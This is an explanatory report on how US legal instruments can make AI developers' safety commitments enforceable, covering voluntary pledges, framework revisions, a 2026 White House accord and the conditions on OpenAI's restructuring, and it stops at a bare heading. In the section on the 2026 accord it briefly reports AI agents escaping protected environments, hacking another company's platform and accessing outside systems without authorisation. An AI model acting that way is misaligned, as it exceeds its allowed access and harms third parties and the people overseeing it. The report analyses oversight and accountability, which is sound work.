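# Conditions attached to regulatory approvals as enforceable AI safety commitments

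## What makes a safety promise legally binding

Large corporate transactions in the United States often need a regulator's permission, or at least its decision not to challenge them in court. A regulator with doubts about a merger or restructuring can try to block it, or can let it proceed on terms the company accepts, which are called conditions of approval. This practice reached frontier AI in October 2025, when California and Delaware declined to oppose the restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after the company accepted safety and governance conditions.

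AI developers also make safety promises on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy covering which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. These are voluntary commitments, meaning the developer has no legal duty to make them and can usually change them without anyone else's agreement. A promise to hold back a model that fails its tests can appear in nearly the same words on a company's website or in an agreement with a state attorney general. Does a regulator that approves a deal with conditions gain anything that a published company policy does not give?

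It can, but how much it gains depends on the legal instrument that carries the promise.

### Five instruments, from weakest to strongest

Under US law the instruments run roughly in this order:

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What the enforcer must prove | Remedy | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, as deception | A material claim likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | An order or injunction; normally no FTC penalty for a first offence | The company |
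| Signed agreement with a regulator | The regulator that signed | Breach of a term | Contract remedies: damages or an order to perform | Both parties together |
| Agency order | The agency, through a federal court | Breach of the order | Civil penalties and injunctions | The agency |
| Consent decree | The government plaintiff, in the court that entered the decree | Breach of a clear term, traditionally to a high standard of proof | Contempt | The court |
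| Statute | Whoever the statute names | Breach of the statutory duty | Whatever the statute provides | The legislature |

A company policy is not an agreement with anyone outside the company. Seven AI companies agreed to a list of safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, but the announcement had no enforcement or compliance mechanism, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The companies intended to follow the commitments only until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several AI governance arrangements, points out that competition also weakens such promises, since a developer that relaxes its standards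 gives its rivals a reason to do the same. It rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design in its sample.

A company that breaks its own policy can still face legal consequences, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC (2025) defines a statement, omission or act as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that matters to the consumer's choices. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), the law firm Kelley Drye argued that this standard covers the White House pledges. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data, and the states have nearly identical powers. The firm conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing"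 give companies leeway, but thought a promise to test for a list of risks was definite enough to enforce.

That seems right for a developer that lies about its testing. It is much less clear for one that openly rewrites its policy before doing what the old version ruled out, because it has misled nobody about its current practice. Materiality is also a difficulty, because the FTC would have to show that a promise about, say, bioweapons thresholds matters to ordinary customers. The FTC also normally cannot obtain civil penalties for simple deception, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What Can You Buy for $51,744?*, although it can once a company has broken an FTC rule or a consent order.

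Enforcement then depends on whether the FTC chooses to bring a case, because private litigants cannot enforce the FTC Act (*Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*). The agency has recently taken an interest in a different kind of AI deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed ideological aims (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). Private groups have turned to state law. In November 2026 four of them sued five leading AI companies under California's unfair competition law to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). But *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) opens with the danger of the technology itself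 rather than a broken safety promise.

A signed agreement prevents a company from changing its promise alone. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the attorney general "shall not object" to the restructuring, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot revise the terms as it could revise a policy. The memorandum sets no penalty amount. If OpenAI broke a term, the state, like any party to a contract, would probably have to prove the breach on the ordinary civil standard (more likely than not) and ask for a remedy. Damages compensate for a loss, and California's loss from a skipped safety review would be hard to quantify. The useful remedy would be an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the company would face punishment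 for contempt only if it breached that order.

With a consent order, the FTC can skip the first of those two steps. The company signs the order and waives its right to judicial review, and the order becomes binding once the Commission makes it final. After that, the FTC has to show only that the company broke the order, not that anyone was deceptive. A federal court sets the civil penalty, which the company pays to the government, and can also issue injunctions. The 2025 maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. It appears to apply in 2026 too, since the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) kept its own penalties at the 2025 level because there was no cost-of-living adjustment this year. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate offence, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, so a single failure lasting a year could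 cost at most about $19.4 million, which is not much for a frontier developer. A large penalty requires many violations, and the outcome in court may depend on how they are counted.

The FTC can also undo its own order. In December 2024 it approved a settlement that banned Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, from offering any service for generating consumer reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to look for orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* then set aside the whole settlement on public-interest grounds. Rytr consented, and the FTC did not need a judge's approval.

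A consent decree does need a judge's approval. The Justice Department (DOJ) files a complaint and a proposed judgment in federal court, the public has at least 60 days to comment, and the judge decides whether the settlement is within the "reaches of the public interest". The US government described this procedure in a note for the OECD's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016), and acknowledged that the judge's inquiry is limited. In August 2026, for example, Judge P. Casey Pitts entered a final judgment on Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, requiring the company to license software source code and sell a networking business, as MLex reported in *HPE-Juniper judge enters final judgment approving settlement with US DOJ* (2026). Several states had objected. Pitts credited them with exposing "machinations at the DOJ" behind the settlement, according to the Daily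 Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval*, but held that they had not shown that the judgment was against the public interest.

Once a judge enters a decree, it is a court order, and breaching it is contempt of court. Courts use civil contempt to compel compliance, through fines or further injunctions, and criminal contempt to punish, which can mean prison. On paper, these sanctions are a far heavier threat than a penalty per violation, but they are harder to impose. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) explained that the government has traditionally needed "clear and convincing evidence" that the defendant violated a "clear and unambiguous" provision. OpenAI's promise to California to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" is so loose that it would give a judge very little to punish even if it were in a decree.

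In 2018 the DOJ began adding terms that made its consent decrees easier to enforce. Jones Day's *DOJ Toughens Antitrust Consent Decree Enforcement* (2018) lists proof on the ordinary civil standard, recovery of the government's legal costs, and a longer decree if a court finds a violation. It also lists a right for the DOJ to terminate the decree on notice, which can weaken enforcement by letting a later administration release a company early.

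A statute applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company consents, and lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Statutes come last in the order because a company cannot negotiate its way out of one, although a statute with small penalties and a single busy enforcer may constrain a company less than a well-drafted decree. State statutes also face federal pressure. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted that a December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to address how state laws that require changes to AI models' accurate outputs can conflict with federal law.

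### Leverage before and after approval

Before a deal closes, delay hurts the company more than the regulator. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the DOJ and then wait. If either agency asks for more information, the companies must supply it and then wait a further set period before they can legally close the deal. The FTC describes this as a "powerful incentive" to hand over information. Companies presumably have an incentive to settle as well, since their investors and lenders are waiting and they might lose a lawsuit.

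A company in that position may accept more than a court would have ordered. Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's plans for over a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's first proposal would have removed the nonprofit from its role overseeing the business. The version that went through kept the nonprofit in control.

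Once a deal closes, the regulator can no longer withhold approval. If something goes wrong, it must sue, carry the burden of proof, and perhaps ask a judge to break up a business that has already combined its staff and systems or sold its new shares. Judges are understandably reluctant to do that. The regulator's remaining leverage is whatever it got in writing before closing. California kept a little leverage by requiring OpenAI's nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a change of control of the business, though the memorandum contains no express veto.

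The subject of a review also limits which conditions a regulator can impose. According to the US note to the OECD, there must be a "close, logical nexus" between an antitrust remedy and the harm to competition, and a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities is hard to justify as a remedy for lost competition. State attorneys general were better placed to seek safety commitments from OpenAI because they supervise charities, and the OpenAI charity's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

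### How a decree changes or ends early

A company cannot alter a consent decree alone, but it can ask the court to. Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), allows relief from a judgment on several grounds, including that "it is no longer equitable" to keep applying the judgment to the future. Some courts had read an older case, on a 1920 decree against the meat-packing industry, as requiring proof of a "grievous wrong" before they would loosen a decree. *Rufo* rejected that reading for decrees that reform public institutions and set a two-part test. The party seeking new terms must show a significant change in facts or law, and the terms must be suitably tailored to that change.

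The case shows how the test works. In 1971 inmates awaiting trial sued over conditions at a Boston jail, and in 1979 the authorities agreed in a consent decree to build a new one. The plan had 309 single cells, which the court later raised to 453, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts in *Inmates of the Suffolk County Jail v. Rufo*. The planners had expected the number of inmates to fall, but it rose. In 1989, with the building still unfinished, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused under the old standard. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the trial court accommodated the increase by allowing double occupancy in up to 100 cells. A few years later the sheriff invoked a new federal law on prison litigation, and an appeals court told the trial court to terminate the decree, according to the Civil Rights Litigation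 Clearinghouse's *Inmates of Suffolk County Jail v. Rufo*.

Inconvenience does not satisfy the test, and a party that saw the change coming and signed anyway carries a heavy burden. An AI developer under a decree would struggle to rely on rapid improvement in models, since everyone in the industry expects it. The developer might have a stronger case for changing a term that required a particular evaluation if later models had made that evaluation meaningless. For some time, it was uncertain whether the flexible standard covered companies at all. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found lower courts divided over how far it reached beyond public institutions. The U.S. Supreme Court later restated the rule in *Horne v. Flores* and again stressed its importance for institutional reform.

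### Five questions for any condition

The name of the instrument only partly determines whether a safety promise is legally binding. The rest depends on the answers to five questions, which apply whether the company runs hospitals, sells concert tickets or trains AI models.

1. Is the duty specific? A judge can check whether a company ran a named test before a release. Nobody can check whether it "prioritized" safety.
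2. Who sees a breach? Antitrust agencies rely on company reports, inspections and complaints from firms that a violation has hurt. A skipped safety test inside an AI company may hurt no one for years, so the complaints may never come.
3. Who can sue? Usually it is only the regulator that made the deal. Outsiders have no right to challenge an FTC settlement, and they cannot use an FTC or DOJ antitrust settlement as evidence of a violation in their own suits for damages.
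4. What does a breach cost? The figure to compare it with is what the company earns by breaking the term, which for an early model release could be a great deal.
5. When does the duty end? The DOJ's standard decree expires after ten years, and FTC orders outside merger cases generally after twenty. California's memorandum has no expiry date, but OpenAI and a future attorney general could end it with two signatures.

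## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers were making safety promises to governments more than two years before OpenAI signed its memorandum with California. Their record of keeping or breaking those promises is the baseline for judging conditions of approval, because it shows what developers do when nobody can take them to court for a breach.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

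Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to pay or employ people to attack their own models and find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They also agreed to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

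The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could release another model at the level of GPT-4 without taking on any duty. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own most advanced model. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments, and no one was assigned to check them.

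In May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below a threshold. This promise is much more demanding than anything in the White House list, although each company chose its own thresholds.

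Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, but several other signatories had not. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft that February and planned to finish it within three months, but did not publish the final version until August. The delay had no formal consequence because the commitments did not provide for one.

### How companies scored

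*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, was the first comprehensive check on the White House promises. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

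The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where 11 companies got zero and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results; the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to advertise them.

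A company could score zero without having broken its commitments. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some of the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The researchers attributed much of this to the vague wording of the commitments. It is unclear, for example, how much "advancing privacy" would be enough.

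It is also unclear how much the commitments changed. The original seven signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. The first group may have had more time to publish documents, but the researchers suspect that its ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, its higher scores reflect those existing practices more than any effect of signing. The study did not score companies that never signed, or any company before July 2023, so it cannot separate the effect of signing from what companies already did. The researchers suggested that companies signing future commitments report after six months on what they had done, and make clear what they would not have done otherwise.

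### Two promises rewritten

Developers' own frameworks provide the clearest evidence of how long voluntary promises last. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

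Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that firm commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the most significant update to the policy so far. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which appears under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". An appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its progress against them, and issue risk reports, with provision for outside review.

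Anthropic gave practical reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Even when a model does well on a test of biological knowledge, it may be unclear whether it would help a real attacker. Competition is also a problem, because a pause by one careful developer may not make anyone safer if less careful ones continue. The policy had always allowed for revision, and in it Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

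Those arguments are reasonable, but they were about as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause matters only when rivals are pressing ahead and pausing would set a developer back. Anthropic removed the commitment before it had to choose whether to pause under those conditions, and it needed nobody's permission. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the change. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

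OpenAI made a comparable change ten months earlier. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could deploy a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or below. It rewrote the framework in April 2025 and added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracked.

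### A release that a promise did change

Before these revisions, the frameworks sometimes affected what companies did. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could provide this much help. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could, but applied the safeguards anyway. They included filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content and tighter security around the model weights, with limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

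The filters use computing power and can block harmless questions, so they put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. The company might have added some of them without a policy. But the policy gave its staff a threshold written in advance and a standard to meet by release day, which probably settled arguments that would otherwise have lasted longer. The approaching release also influenced the policy. Eight days beforehand, Anthropic amended it to narrow the range of insiders whose attempts at theft its security had to withstand.

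### The White House accord of September 2026

Several security incidents in 2026 put voluntary commitments under much more pressure. In July, according to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other groups, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their supposedly protected environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

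On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
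2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The outside audit and the board committee go beyond the 2023 commitments, which asked for external red-teaming but not for anyone to examine a company's controls as a whole. But the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak test that runs as designed would pass. The text published in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains no named test, no deadline and no threshold at which a company must hold a model back, and it does not require the company to publish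 the audit.

A breach of the accord has no formal consequences. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the accord was a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as complete, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Nobody can enforce OpenAI's safety promises to the President, but a San Francisco judge can enforce a separate set of safety promises that the company has made.

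In August the administration finalised a separate voluntary framework under which companies share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it was hard for outsiders to judge whether a company was following it.

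### False safety claims and the FTC inquiry

When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC had opened an inquiry that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. It confirmed the inquiry to reporters on 30 September, the day after the signing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

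On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An agency can use these compulsory requests to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The source also said that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and make top executives testify.

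The request for marketing materials matters because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what it knew or did. Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, but its records show that it skipped the test on one model. Editing the website afterwards would stop the company from deceiving anyone new, but the claim would still have been false when earlier customers read it.

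A developer that announces in March that it will no longer run the test, and releases an untested model in April, has told its customers the truth. The Anthropic and OpenAI revisions would likewise make poor deception cases, because both companies published the new wording. A lawyer could argue that the old promise was deceptive from the start, but would have to show that the company never meant to keep it or knew that it could not. The evidence for that is usually in internal emails. Basu noted that, on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had received internal safety warnings well before the hacks and had dismissed them. Such warnings could help show what a company knew when it made a public claim.

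Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy may have made the company easier to sue in one respect, because it moved from promises to disclosure. A promise to pause in some future emergency is difficult to prove false, but an investigator can check what the company says in a risk report about its tests and findings against its files. The change also gave up a limit on the company's conduct.

The FTC can also pursue unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement. It must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company cannot escape such a case by rewriting its policy. Injury is difficult to show, however, because the known hacking incidents mostly hit companies and public bodies, and a model that might one day help a terrorist has not yet injured a consumer. If the FTC finds a violation and the company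 settles, the result would be a consent order, which could turn safety claims the company was once free to edit into duties backed by penalties.

Investors can enforce a different set of claims. When a company sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a false statement in its registration documents if the statement matters to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. This liability encourages companies to be frank. In November 2026, Anthropic warned in its amended filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

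### The suit to halt frontier development

Two days after that filing, on 12 November, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their complaint quotes the warning in its opening pages, along with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for the groups.

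The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. They want the court to stop the companies from, among other things, building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. A developer that had fully followed its safety framework would still be a defendant, and it could not escape the case by changing the framework.

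That approach makes the case much harder. In a deception suit, a judge compares a statement with the facts, but here a judge would have to decide that developing the most advanced models is itself unlawful, and then order five of the largest AI developers to stop. The groups must also show that they lost money or property. They argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

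Two of the legal teams on the complaint, Gerstein Harrow and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already filed a narrower class action against OpenAI over the July hacking incident, under California's computer-crime statute. In that case, they argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by pointing out that its agents acted on their own.

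## The conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

The nonprofits suing to halt frontier development have to show that they lost money or property. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not have to show such a loss before they questioned OpenAI's restructuring, because OpenAI began as a charity and their offices supervise charities.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and it is based in San Francisco. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Its certificate of incorporation forbids it to operate for anyone's private gain, as Rob Wiblin noted in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the restructuring. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It kept full control of the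 subsidiary and capped investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit.

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". This group cannot easily sue on its own behalf. California's attorney general has authority under the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes the office primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents. The act also covers charities from other states that do business in California.

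California's and Delaware's influence over OpenAI's business depended on the nonprofit's control of it. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, explained on a podcast that an attorney general who supervises a charity can also reach a company the charity runs. If the charity became an ordinary shareholder, most of that influence would disappear.

### How the plan changed

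OpenAI's first plan would have had that effect. In December 2024 it announced that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold a minority of the PBC's shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says that if the PBC had disregarded the mission, only its shareholders could have gone to court. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring. Its leaders include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and Whitmer, whose organisation is also suing OpenAI over the July 2026 hacking incident.

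Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain argued in *An Open Letter* that giving up control of the company would violate the duty the nonprofit's directors owe to its beneficiaries. The next month, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain objected that the directors of the public benefit corporation would still have no overriding duty to the mission unless the company wrote one into its certificate of incorporation.

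Safety became more prominent in September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

Under the terms agreed in October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The restructuring removed the profit caps. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states (The Philadelphia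 Inquirer, 2025).

### Control through Class N shares

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) has 28 numbered clauses. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Many of the clauses concern what the PBC will do, but the PBC did not sign in its own name. To enforce those clauses, California would therefore probably have to sue the nonprofit and ask a court to make it use its control over the PBC.

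The nonprofit's control of the PBC depends on Class N stock, which only the nonprofit holds. Under clause 2, the holder appoints all the PBC's directors and can remove them. Under clause 7, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for certain steps, such as changing its mission, selling material assets or creating other shares that can vote on directors. The nonprofit keeps these rights only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board may decide to give them up. The memorandum does not forbid this, but it would presumably count as a change of control, so the nonprofit would have to notify California first.

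The nonprofit is not the only party that can remove directors. The PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the shareholdings at closing, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take the votes of about 90% of all the other shares, which is impossible without Microsoft.

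A more serious weakness is that seven of the nonprofit's eight directors were also directors of the PBC when the restructuring closed. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's board has little value if its directors would be dismissing themselves. Clause 21 requires these directors to take annual training from the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each board.

Clause 14 slightly reduces the overlap between the two boards. Within a year, at least one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI can comply by removing one existing director from the PBC's board, without appointing anyone new or anyone who knows about AI safety. Clause 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgement, but the PBC's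 board decides who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the eight directors as plausibly failing that test, including Taylor, whose company is an OpenAI customer.

### Who decides on safety

An ordinary PBC's directors balance profit against the public benefit. On "safety and security issues", clause 8 of the memorandum requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The PBC had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, so the duty that Not For Private Gain found missing in May now exists, but only for safety and security. The rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, for example. The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security", so a decision to cut the team that tests models could count as either a safety issue or a budget issue.

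Clauses 9 to 11 concern the SSC, which remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

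This power partly makes up for companies' freedom to loosen their voluntary frameworks. The memorandum does not mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can still loosen the framework's thresholds, as it did in April 2025, but the committee does not have to approve a release because it meets the looser thresholds. Clause 11 also does not require the committee to refuse a release, however dangerous the model.

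The details of the committee's authority are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and the contract with the PBC, neither of which OpenAI has published. Both were still unavailable almost a year after the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which has asked OpenAI to release them. California must receive the contract and any material amendments "promptly", so it might not see an amendment until after OpenAI has made it. The nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but there is no minimum notice period.

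When the deal closed, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could use this access to borrow engineers and computing power for its own tests, so a lack of staff would be hard to blame on the memorandum.

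### What California receives

Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Delaware law does not require PBCs to publish such a report. But the clause does not specify what the report must contain, so one about new medicines and school projects might satisfy it without mentioning safety tests.

Under clause 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". California can put safety on the agenda, and Whitmer thought OpenAI would find it hard to refuse extra meetings. However, the memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to report a failed evaluation or a security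 incident.

The 21-day notice in clause 19 covers four events:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission in its charter
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice period starts only when the attorney general's office has all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot start it with a vague letter. California can also demand more information, but it cannot veto the change. If it objects, it has three weeks to persuade OpenAI or ask a judge for an injunction. Releasing a new model does not require notice.

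Under clause 20, California can charge the nonprofit for experts it hires, but only when they review the events that require notice. If the attorney general wanted an outside specialist to examine OpenAI's testing for bioweapons risks, the state would have to pay. The parties did not appoint an independent monitor, so between meetings California depends mostly on what OpenAI, its employees or journalists disclose.

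### Disputes and termination

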